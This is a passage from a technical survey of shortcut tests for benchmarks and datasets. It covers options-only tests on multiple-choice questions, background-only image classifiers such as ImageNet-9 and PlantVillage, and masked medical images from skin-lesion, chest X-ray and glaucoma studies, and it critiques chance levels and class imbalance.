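Designers increasingly use blind tests to show that a new benchmark is free of shortcuts. *From Knowing to Abstaining*, the September 2026 paper that introduced VAD-R, audited several benchmarks of unanswerable questions. It trained small classifiers to predict whether the image contains enough evidence to answer, using the internal activations of an image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when the model was given only the text (question and options) or only the image.

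| Benchmark or subset | Why a question is unanswerable | AUC, text only | AUC, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, missing answer | The correct option is gone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MM-UPD, mismatched answers | The options don't fit the question | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | The image doesn't fit the question | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| TUBench, tables | A table cell is blank | 0.50 | 1.00 |
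| UNK-VQA | Someone edited the image or question | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| VAD-R | A natural photograph lacks the evidence | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Some of the high scores are clear evidence of shortcuts. In the TUBench tables, a blank cell marks a question as unanswerable, even without the question text. The text-only score for mismatched answers is weaker evidence. A careful reader can tell without the image that the options don't fit the question, so a near-perfect score may reflect the intended reasoning.

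VAD-R's scores are low partly because of how its makers chose the questions. They started with 30,386 candidates and trained a text-only classifier on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict which were answerable. They kept roughly the third on which the classifier did worst, then used another model to check the unanswerable ones. The final audit used the same kind of classifier on the same model's activations. Its near-chance score shows that the filter worked against that kind of classifier, but is weaker evidence about other kinds.

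The audit also covered only 300 questions, so with five-fold cross-validation each classifier trained on about 240. With 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.033. A measured AUC of 0.48 is therefore compatible with a true value of up to about 0.55. Training on the 1,226 questions in VAD-R's own training set and testing on these 300 would be a stronger check, and fine-tuning a different language model would be stronger still.

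An options-only experiment shows that this kind of filter can fail badly. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders. Haiku answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, compared with about 0.2 expected from guessing. Ovcharov then deleted every question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, its accuracy was 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

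By that measure the remaining questions were clean, but other models still answered many of them from the options alone. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. These models were only prompted, so a model trained on the options might do better.

Ovcharov checked whether a preference for certain positions could explain the scores. If a model chooses position j with probability q_j, and the correct answer is there with probability r_j, a model that ignores the content will score Σ q_j · r_j on average. Subtracting this from the actual score leaves the part that depends on content:

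| Model | Options-only score | Expected from position alone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears to beat chance only because it chose option A 92% of the time, and A is correct for 29% of the questions.

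Memorization could also explain the scores, because the exam has been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked the models to reproduce it. An examiner made up that wording, so a model could hardly derive it from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But the models were no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than other questions, so Ovcharov found no evidence that memorization explains the scores.

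Legal knowledge is a more likely source of the options-only score. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "Perform minor everyday transactions" and "Perform various everyday transactions". Only the one with "minor" matches the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code. A model that has learned the code's wording can pick that option without the question, so the score comes at least partly from a semantic leak. The exam still fails to test whether the model can apply the law to the question.

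The same test on LEXam, another collection of law questions, gave scores at chance because the options have the form "i and iii" and refer to numbered statements in the question. Without the question, these options contain no legal content for any model to recognize.

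## Photographs with the object removed or scrambled

Cutting an object out of a photograph leaves a hole with a size, a position and sometimes a recognizable outline, whereas leaving the question out of a benchmark removes it completely. *Noise or Signal* is the clearest early study of backgrounds partly because it removed objects in three different ways, so we can see how much the hole matters.

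The study uses ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, so random guessing is right 11.1% of the time. Many ImageNet photographs come with a hand-drawn box around the object. One version of ImageNet-9 fills the box with black, and another fills it with copies of the surrounding background. A third uses an automatic outlining program to black out only the object, leaving its silhouette.

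The study trained a new network on each version, then tested it on images with the same kind of corruption and on the ordinary photographs:

| Training images | Accuracy on matching test images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Black box over the object | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Box filled with background | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Black silhouette | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 86.0% |

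The study summarizes the background-only results as "around 40-50%". That fits the scores on ordinary photographs but is too low for the matching test images, especially the silhouettes. The silhouettes show the object's outline, so the 70.9% is not a background-only score. A silhouette also leaves more of the surroundings visible than a box does, which may explain part of its higher score. But the silhouette network and the black-box network both scored 42.5% on the background-filled images, so the silhouette network had apparently learned no more about backgrounds.

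The 50.3% score is the most trustworthy of the three. By Fano's inequality, it implies that the network's input images carry at least 0.68 of the label's 3.17 bits. That network's accuracy also fell by only about one point on ordinary photographs, while the black-box network's fell by 12 and the silhouette network's by 22. Those two had probably learned to use the black shapes, though ordinary photographs may also have differed more from their training images.

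### Hiding the hole

In the background-filled version, a program hides the size and shape of the box by filling it with background from the same photograph. It takes the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the box, repeats it until it covers a whole image, and copies the matching part into the box. The study avoided neural networks that generate a plausible filling, because such a network might learn that insects often sit on flowers and add an insect.

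The tiling may not hide the box very well. In *Noise or Signal*, a network trained only on cut-out objects against black scored 23.6% on the black-box images and 22.6% on the tiled ones. The paper attributes these scores to the size of the box. If so, tiling hid almost none of that information. Alternatively, the automatic outlines may have been rough and left scraps of scenery around the cut-out objects, from which the network learned something about backgrounds. The mask-only check described earlier would directly measure how much the box reveals about the class.

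Boxes can also miss objects. If a photograph shows two dogs and only one has a box, the other remains in the "background". The researchers removed such images by hand from the test set but not from the training set.

### Exchanging the backgrounds

The scores so far show what information about the class the backgrounds contain. To test whether ordinary classifiers use that information, *Noise or Signal* pasted the cut-out objects onto new backgrounds. In one test set, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a bird might appear on a branch from another bird photograph. In the other, it comes from a randomly chosen class. Both sets involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the link between background and class.

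After training on an enlarged ImageNet-9 with about four times as many images, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 96.3% on ordinary photographs. It scored 89.9% when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% when they were pasted onto random backgrounds, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap between ordinary photographs and random backgrounds is larger, at 20.7 points, because it includes some damage from the pasting.

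The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across five architectures trained on the enlarged set, and from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The study's experiments did not explain why the ImageNet networks depend less on the background. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images made no noticeable difference.

The researchers also trained a network on the images with random backgrounds, where the scenery was unrelated to the class. It scored about 15% on the tiled background-only images. A network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs scored 40.5% on those images, so most of that 40.5% must come from links between scenery and class learned in training, not from the boxes. The 15% score is still about seven standard errors above guessing, so the boxes or the fill may provide a small clue.

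### Small patches

A simpler way to exclude the object is to keep only a small piece of the picture without it. In Shamir's face study, accuracy on patches without any face, hair or clothes ranged from 13.5% to 99%, depending on the collection. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a later test in which a convolutional network recognized people in the Yale Faces B collection 87.8% of the time from a 20-by-20-pixel corner of the image, compared with 3.57% for guessing.

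Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended the method to nine collections of objects and scenes. Classifiers trained on patches of 20 by 20 pixels did better than chance on all nine. On PASCAL, a collection of varied photographs, accuracy was 7.6%, where chance was 5.3%. On COIL-100, a set of objects photographed on a turntable, accuracy was 70.6%, where chance was 1%.

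The main experiment took these patches from the center of each picture, where the object usually is, although Erukude and colleagues describe all of them as seemingly blank background. COIL-100 also has no background to test, because its makers removed it. The related COIL-20 set shows each object from angles 5 degrees apart. If COIL-100 does too, a random split would give most test views a nearly identical view in the training data. A classifier could then match patches of the object's surface, which would not be a shortcut in the sense used here.

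The result for NEC Animals, another set photographed under controlled conditions, is much better evidence. Model and Shamir repeated that test with patches from the bottom right corner, which contained only the standard backdrop. Accuracy was 33.7% for 60 objects, against 1.7% for guessing, and it rose to 45.5% with corners of 200 by 200 pixels. They suggest that when all the images of an object are taken in one session, they share a signature caused by slight changes in lighting or even in the temperature of the camera's sensor. They propose photographing the classes in random order so that no session contains only one class.

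### Eight pixels

PlantVillage is a popular collection of 54,305 photographs used to train classifiers to recognize plant diseases. Each photograph shows a single leaf on a gray or black background, and the 38 labels combine a crop with a disease or with "healthy". *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reduced every photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A random forest trained on those pixels alone predicted the correct label 49.0% of the time.

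Noyan compares the 49% score with the 2.6% expected from guessing uniformly among 38 labels. The largest class, diseased orange leaves, makes up about a tenth of the collection, so the proper chance level is nearer 10%, still far below 49%. As a control, Noyan applied the same procedure to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, and got 11.7%. Always guessing the most common digit would score about 11%, so the method does not produce high scores by itself.

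Two other factors could have raised the PlantVillage score. A long leaf can reach the edge of the frame, so some of the eight pixels may show leaf. PlantVillage also has several photographs of some leaves, and Noyan's random split could have put photographs of the same leaf in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by leaf would show how much of the 49% depends on recognizing the same backdrop in the same light.

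Noyan distinguishes two sources of such scores. *Background bias* arises because objects usually appear in certain surroundings, as fish do in water. *Capture bias* comes from the camera, the lighting and the photographer's habits. Gray paper has no natural connection with potato blight, so Noyan attributes the PlantVillage result to capture bias. If this is right, removing the background will not fully solve the problem, because the same light also falls on the leaf.

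Noyan tested this by giving a random forest a single number for each photograph, its blurriness. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole images, 10.0% for leaves alone and 10.8% for backgrounds alone. Noyan concludes that the leaves are about as biased as the backgrounds. These figures are weak evidence, because always predicting the largest class would score about as well. A random forest does not necessarily predict the largest class when its input is useless, however, so we would need a run with shuffled labels to know whether blurriness helped at all.

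*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, 2026) reports that a trained network scored 98.97% on original PlantVillage images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. This version of PlantVillage has 15 classes, the largest with about 16% of the images. Molhi uses a bias coefficient of 0.762, which is one minus the ratio of 23.58 to 98.97, to argue that the network relies mainly on the leaf. The coefficient would be the same if the network relied on how the light fell on the leaf.

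The background-only score also understates how much information the backgrounds contain, because the network was not retrained on them. Dalal and colleagues also did not retrain, and they scored only 12.9% on PlantVillage patches of 400 pixels. Noyan's retrained model scored far higher with eight pixels and more than twice as many classes.

Unequal classes can produce the opposite error. On DeepWeeds, a nine-class set of photographs of Australian weeds, Dalal and colleagues found an average patch accuracy of 51.7%, against 11.1% for uniform guessing. When they balanced the test set, accuracy fell to about chance. Average per-class accuracy was close to 11% even before balancing. A network that gave every patch the same label would get this per-class average, and would score about 50% overall if that label were correct for half the patches. On OpenSprayer, a two-class set of field photographs,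 patch accuracy averaged 70.2% and stayed above chance after balancing for all four networks.

### Locating the signal

A background-only score does not show whether the network used color, texture or the objects in the scene. One way to find out is to train on a series of corruptions that each keep a different kind of information. The most thorough example is the work of Zeng and colleagues on telling three image collections apart, where guessing gives 33.3% and the original images 82.0%. Besides the filters and shuffles described earlier, they tried these versions:

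| Version of the images | What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | Most of the picture, with fewer traces of file compression | 77.4% |
| Contours of objects | Shapes, without names, colors or texture | 73.2% |
| Depth map | Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Edges | Places where brightness changes sharply | 71.0% |
| Segmentation map | The kind of thing at each point, such as "sky" | 69.8% |
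| Paragraph-long caption | A description in words | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | A shorter description | 63.8% |
| Labeled boxes | Names and positions of objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels shuffled in the same order for every image | Colors, with some information about position | 58.5% |

The average color is useful mostly because images in one collection, YFCC, are darker than those in the others. The full mix of colors, which random pixel shuffling preserves, adds less than four points of accuracy over the average color. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order adds another six, since the network can then learn what usually appears at each position. Shuffling 16-pixel patches barely lowers accuracy, so the arrangement of the whole scene adds little as long as small areas stay intact.

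The captions show that the collections also differ in subject matter, because a caption contains no pixels. The rebuilt images suggest the same, because rebuilding should suppress differences in file compression, yet it lowered accuracy by less than five points.

Contours give a score 40 points above guessing, one-sentence captions 30 and average color 15. These gains add up to 85 points, but the original images give only 49, so much of the information is redundant. The series shows which kinds of information are sufficient for a given score, but not which kinds the network uses when it has all of them.

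The transformations are also imperfect. Neural networks produced the contours, depth maps and captions, and their mistakes may depend on image quality. For example, a blurry photograph may produce fewer contours, so a contour drawing could contain some information about the camera.

The same approach works when the label is an object. If a cow-or-penguin classifier scored 85% given only the average color of each photograph, the green of the grass would be a likely cause. If it scored at chance on average colors but well on shuffled patches, we would look for a texture, which could be the grass or the penguins' feathers.

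### What scrambled and filtered photographs still show

Shuffling patches scrambles both the object and the background, so patches large enough to preserve background features such as grass often also preserve parts of the object, such as a beak.

*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* trained networks on shuffled tiles from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 59% on the original photographs and 10%, exactly chance, after shuffling single pixels. It was 28.4% with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and 30.3% with tiles of 32 by 32. The thesis presents above-chance scores on shuffled images as evidence of bias. But Imagenette includes golf balls and a species of fish, and a tile can easily show dimples or scales. The 28.4% may come from such details of the object, from backgrounds or from both.

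The thesis's scores for small datasets are less reliable. On COIL-20, accuracy fell from 20% with single pixels to 13% with 16-pixel tiles and 10% with 32-pixel tiles. Larger tiles cannot contain less information, because shuffling their pixels further would produce the single-pixel version. The decline must therefore come from imperfect training or chance variation in a test set of only 140 images.

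Filters can also leave an object's shape in place. Removing the low frequencies of a photograph makes it look almost blank, but sharp outlines consist largely of high frequencies, so much of the shape remains along with the texture, too faint for people to notice. Zeng and colleagues had to increase the contrast of their filtered examples to make them easier for readers to see, yet their network classified such images almost as well as the originals. Removing the high frequencies instead leaves a blurred blob, which may be enough to tell a standing cow from a penguin.

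Human eyesight is therefore a poor test of whether a corruption has removed the semantics. Model and Shamir argue that if people cannot recognize an object in a patch but a program can classify it, the program is probably not recognizing the object. That does not follow, because a program might identify a mug from the exact color of its glaze, which is a property of the mug, even if no person could do so from 400 pixels.

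Photographs of objects pasted onto random backgrounds would allow a better check of whether shuffling patches removes information about the object. If we train a network on shuffled versions of these photographs, the background cannot help it predict the class, so any accuracy above chance must come from the object or from artifacts of the pasting. Apart from those artifacts, the accuracy indicates how much information about the object survives the shuffle. Repeating the test with smaller patches would show at what size that information disappears. Running the same shuffles on backgrounds alone would show whether information about the background survives at that size.

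### Shortcut or legitimate context

Even a perfect background-only test cannot show whether using the background is a mistake. People rely on surroundings too, and *Noise or Signal* acknowledges that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. A pale smudge on open water is more likely to be a boat than a car, so a classifier that ignored the water would lose useful evidence.

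The counterargument is that surroundings change more than objects do. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) gives the example of automatic wildlife cameras. Classifiers trained on pictures from these cameras lose much of their accuracy at new locations, even though the animals look the same, because they depend on the scenery at the training locations.

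Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses. Which one applies depends on whether the link between background and label, which Puli and colleagues write as p_D(z | y), is the same where people will use the model as it was in the training data. Suppose the shape of a blurry animal makes a cow twice as likely as a penguin, and the animal is standing on grass. If 90% of cows and 10% of penguins in the training photographs stand on grass, the background multiplies the odds by nine, to 18 to 1, and the correct probability of a cow is 95%. The grass is useful context wherever those percentages hold. On the Falkland Islands, some penguins live on pasture. If grass is equally common under both animals there, it is irrelevant and the correct probability is 67%, but the classifier will use it as a shortcut and still give 95%.

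The results in *Noise or Signal* suggest that a classifier would lose little accuracy by ignoring the background. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, instead of on ordinary photographs, reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. But a network trained on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds, which keep the link between scenery and class, scored only 75.0%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images. Ignoring the background accounts for about two points, little more than the sampling error. The loss would probably be larger for small or blurry objects, where context helps most.

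Testing a background-only model on another dataset shows whether the link between background and label holds there. Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, changes this link on purpose, but ordinary collections also work. Model and Shamir trained classifiers to separate cars from animals using small patches from one of four collections. The classifiers scored 63% to 73% on new patches from the same collection, but only 48% to 52% on the other three, where guessing gives 50%. What they had learned was specific to one collection. However, each test used few images, and the standard error was at least 2 to 4 points, so the tests could have missed a weak link common to several collections.

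Erukude and colleagues propose distinguishing context from capture bias without a second dataset by filtering the images, retraining the network and checking whether accuracy changes. They expect a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse shapes and fine detail, to weaken visible context but preserve or even strengthen the hidden traces of a camera session. The results in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* fit this only loosely. For background patches, the transform lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 17% to 13% and raised it on COIL-20 from 27.8% to 31.4%, a difference of five test images. On a small set of face photographs, also taken under controlled conditions, accuracy fell slightly instead of rising. On lung scans, the transform raised accuracy from 44% to 56%, but applying a smoothing filter first lowered it to 33.4%.

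Even with larger test sets, the method would need an assumption about which kinds of signal are stable. Filtering can separate an image's fine detail from its coarse shapes, but it provides no evidence about whether cows in another country also stand on grass.

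## Medical images with the diseased region hidden

Melanoma appears in a skin lesion and pneumonia in the lungs, so researchers know which part of a medical image to hide. If a network trained without that part still predicts the diagnosis, it may be using traces of the scanner or hospital. It may also be using effects of the illness that remain visible, such as the patient's position, attached equipment or changes in the rest of the body.

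### Skin lesions behind a box

Bissoto and colleagues trained networks to tell melanomas from benign lesions in close-up photographs of skin. They used 2,594 images from ISIC, a large public archive, and 872 from the Atlas, a collection for teaching dermatologists. They hid the lesion in three stages, retraining the network each time:

1. Black out the lesion's pixels but leave its outline visible.
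2. Cover the outline with a black box.
3. Enlarge any small box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the image, to hide the lesion's diameter as well.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, list the average AUCs over ten runs:

| What the network sees | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.863 | 0.835 |
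| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Chance is 0.5, which matches the result from the blank images described earlier. On ISIC, the network with the largest boxes therefore kept more than half of the full network's lead over chance. It also scored higher than networks given only maps of the features dermatologists look for inside a lesion.

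Bissoto and colleagues call the result "shocking" because it exceeds the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved with the lesions in view. The comparison is loose, partly because the dermatologists judged different images (100 photographs from the ISIC Archive, only 20 of which showed melanomas). The choice of images can greatly affect the score. On the Atlas, a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to score lesions reaches 0.917, which the 2019 paper attributes to the Atlas containing many textbook cases. The network had also trained on labeled images from the same archive. Its score is good evidence of information outside the lesion because it exceeds 0.5, the AUC expected by chance, and that evidence doesn't depend on the dermatologists' score.

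Some of that information comes from the box. In their follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, so every photograph had the same background. With a box over the lesion, the images should then differ only in the size and position of the box, which makes this the mask-only check described earlier. On ISIC, the AUC was 0.670 with ordinary boxes and 0.598 with the enlarged ones, so the enlarged box alone is enough to produce almost half of the 0.211 lead over chance. On the Atlas, the enlarged box alone gave an AUC of 0.641, which is enough for about two thirds of the lead there.

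The enlarged boxes still vary in size because a very large lesion needs a bigger box, and because part of the box falls outside the frame when a lesion is off center. Size is a legitimate clinical sign, since melanomas are usually more than 6 mm across. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that photographers follow no guidelines for keeping sizes comparable between images, so a lesion's width in pixels depends on the magnification as well as on the disease.

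The rest of the lead must come from the visible skin and whatever lies on it. To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven artifacts by hand in all 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and adhesive patches. None correlated more than modestly with malignancy. Networks could easily detect the artifacts, though, with AUCs from 0.713 for gel bubbles to 0.979 for patches when 90% of each ISIC image was covered. The classifier may combine several weak cues, or it may use differences in equipment that people cannot see. Bissoto and colleagues think the second is more likely.

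The scores on the Atlas suggest that the cues are not specific to one archive. The cues could come from habits that photographers in both collections share, or from something about the skin of people with melanoma. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Scores that match the most common label

Two other studies of cancer images support the result much more weakly than they appear to when we compare their scores with the right chance level.

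Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected that a rectangular box destroys the lesion's shape, which doctors use for diagnosis. They made masks that preserve the shape and trained a network on 10,015 photographs from the HAM10000 collection. Accuracy was 82.2% on the ordinary photographs and exactly 80.88% in all four runs on the masks alone, although the masks differed greatly in size. Two of the four runs that combined masks with photographs also gave 80.88%.

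Trivedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on spurious correlations. A simpler explanation is that it classified every lesion as benign. About 80.5% of HAM10000 is benign if actinic keratoses, which are precancerous, count as malignant. If the network did call every lesion benign, it learned nothing from the masked images and very little from the ordinary photographs. An AUC would have shown which explanation is right.

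The other study, *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and much larger. The researchers cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and center of images in 13 cancer datasets. They trained four kinds of network on the patches and report accuracies of up to 93%, which they compare with a chance level of 50%.

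However, most of these datasets are unbalanced. One of the networks, VGG16, scored about 80.21% on every set of patches from ISIC-2016 and about 80.5% on every set from ISIC-2017, which match the percentages of benign images in the official test sets of those collections. On DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000, all four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners, which is hard to explain unless every network gave every patch the same label.

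Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the tests with equal numbers of images in each class, but the test data seem to have remained unbalanced. On PathMNIST, a collection of bowel tissue images, one network detected every positive case, and its accuracy and precision were both 81.36%. This happens when a network always answers "cancer" and 81.36% of the test images have that label. With balanced test images, its accuracy would have been 50%. On ISIC-2018, the networks were about 63% accurate on the patches but detected only 2% to 8% of the cancers, so they were nearly always answering "no cancer". Accuracy on DermaMNIST patches often exceeded 90% after balancing, which would be strong evidence of a shortcut if the test set was also balanced.

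Another problem with the tissue datasets is that a small patch from the corner of an image may still contain cancerous cells, since a microscope slide of a tumor has no separate background as a photograph of a mole does. In a collection of 277,524 breast tissue images, every network scored at least about 85% on the patches. Labeling every image cancer-free would score only about 72%, so the patches do contain information about the label. But that information could be the color and texture of the tumor, which would be a semantic leak rather than a shortcut.

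After balancing, accuracy on the ISIC-2019 patches was close to chance. The study therefore provides much less support for a widespread shortcut than its headline figures appear to provide, although it does not rule one out.

### One source for each diagnosis

Datasets for a new disease often combine images from several places, because no hospital has enough of its own. If the images for each diagnosis come from a different place, a classifier can predict the diagnosis by recognizing the place.

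Write s for the source of an image. A classifier that can recognize the source, and nothing else, has a best possible accuracy of

Σ_s p(s) · max_y p(y | s)

where p(s) is the share of images from source s. Suppose a dataset has two sources of equal size. If every patient from one has the disease and every patient from the other is healthy, the classifier can score 100%. If the disease rates are 80% and 20%, it can score 80%. If both rates are 50%, it can only score 50%, however easy the sources are to tell apart.

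Maguolo and Nanni tested this on chest X-rays in 2020, when most systems for detecting COVID-19 took their positive cases from a single online collection. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square of 300 by 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection from the other three was:

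| Compared with | Content | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Hospital X-rays | 0.928 |
| CheXpert | Hospital X-rays | 0.987 |
| Kaggle | Children's X-rays | 0.993 |

Differences in contrast and image proportions explain little of this. Maguolo and Nanni evened out the contrast, cropped the images to similar proportions, and used a smaller square, and the AUCs were still 0.921 to 0.974. They mention an early system that reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 cases from this collection and 50 healthy cases from the Kaggle one. A network could have reached that score by recognizing the source or by telling adults from children.

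They then trained networks to separate COVID-19 from everything else, leaving one of the other collections out of training and using it for the negative test cases. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out NIH, 0.62 for CheXpert and 0.36 for Kaggle. The networks had learned to recognize the negative collections in their training data, and they labeled nearly everything else as COVID-19. The Kaggle images looked least like those negatives, so they received the highest COVID-19 scores.

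The lungs were hidden in this experiment too, so the ideal score was 0.5. The results show that most of the signal around the edges came from particular collections. The experiment did not test how well a network could diagnose COVID-19 from visible lungs.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) examined systems trained on such data. COVIDx, the most widely used collection, combined five repositories. One supplied nearly all the children's X-rays, none of which showed COVID-19, and the COVID-19 images from another consistently contained a disk-shaped marker. Three published systems scored 86% to 88% on the three-class COVIDx dataset, but 22% to 45% on X-rays from a hospital in Leeds. A system that always answered "COVID-19" would have scored 44.6% on the Leeds X-rays.

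Differences in labelling, as well as source recognition, may explain the drop. Of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images that COVIDx took from one repository, only 264 were originally labelled pneumonia, so the systems had learned a different task from the one in Leeds.

The large X-ray collections in use today are also easy to tell apart. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network almost perfectly identified which of four collections an X-ray came from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The X-rays were whole, and many had text printed on them. By the formula above, such a score indicates a shortcut to a diagnosis only if the disease rate differs between collections. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) points out that the collections in such a test need to share diagnoses, because otherwise a network could identify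 the source by recognizing the disease.

A source test takes little work to add to an existing project. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) keeps the network, cropping and image processing of a breast-cancer system unchanged and replaces only the labels, so the system learns to predict the dataset instead of the diagnosis. Masking the diseased region as well, as Maguolo and Nanni did, shows whether the source can be recognized from the rest of the image. A table of diagnoses by source then shows how much recognizing the source could help a classifier predict the diagnosis.

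### X-rays without lungs and eyes without the optic disc

The X-rays in PadChest all come from one hospital, so differences between collections cannot explain a high score on it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 of these images to train networks to detect five conditions, with separate networks for whole X-rays, X-rays without the lungs, and the lungs alone. They removed the lungs in two ways: along their outline, which leaves the heart visible, and with a box, which also hides the heart.

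All the networks beat chance. For effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 when the training and test images had the same kind of mask. The network trained with a box over the lungs scored 0.74 for pneumonia.

Sourget and colleagues also fitted a simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. Those three facts could explain part of the networks' performance on the masked images, but apparently not all. Patient identity may also have contributed if the paper's 80/20 split of images put X-rays from the same patient in both parts.

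A radiology resident with five years of experience tried the same task on a small sample. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask followed the outline of the lungs. The resident's low detection rate suggests that the networks were using something radiologists do not normally look for. That cue may still be related to the disease, since the resident had no practice with masked X-rays and the networks had tens of thousands of labeled examples.

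The results for glaucoma were very different. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and from the cup, a hollow within the disc. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs:

| What the network sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |
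| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |

The network did no better than chance with a box over the disc, so the test showed no shortcut in the surroundings. It scored higher, at 0.58, with a disc-shaped hole, which suggests that the hole itself may be informative.

The network trained on the disc alone had a different problem. Its AUC rose to 1.0 when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the cutout in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, so it had evidently learned to associate a large disc with glaucoma. Doctors look at the size of the cup relative to the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease, and it varies between populations, which makes it a nuisance. Hiding the disc could not have exposed this shortcut, because disc size is a feature of the disc itself.

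Brain scans can contain a strong signal outside the diseased organ. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) removed the brain from each scan and trained simple classifiers on features that pretrained networks extracted from the rest. Their accuracy across four classes was 84.1% to 88.5%, compared with 91.5% to 93.8% on whole scans and 25% by chance. The brain-shaped hole may have helped, because its outline shows the level and angle of the slice, and different tumors tend to appear in different slices. But networks fine-tuned on whole scans lost only 0.4 to 1.3 points when the background was removed at test time, so they mostly did not rely on this possible shortcut.

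### Information that experts cannot see

The resident's failure to diagnose patients from masked X-rays would be stronger evidence of a shortcut if experts could see everything medically relevant in a scan. Research on predicting a patient's race shows that scans contain information about the patient that experts cannot see.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists generally regard this as impossible. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital system.

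They then trained networks on corrupted images to find the source of the information. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the work, gives more detail on these tests. Filtering out the low frequencies left images so faint that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, yet the networks still predicted race accurately. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave a score above chance.

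No single region was responsible either. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained a separate network on each one. These are the AUCs for telling White patients from all others, arranged as the squares are in the image:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| **Middle** | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
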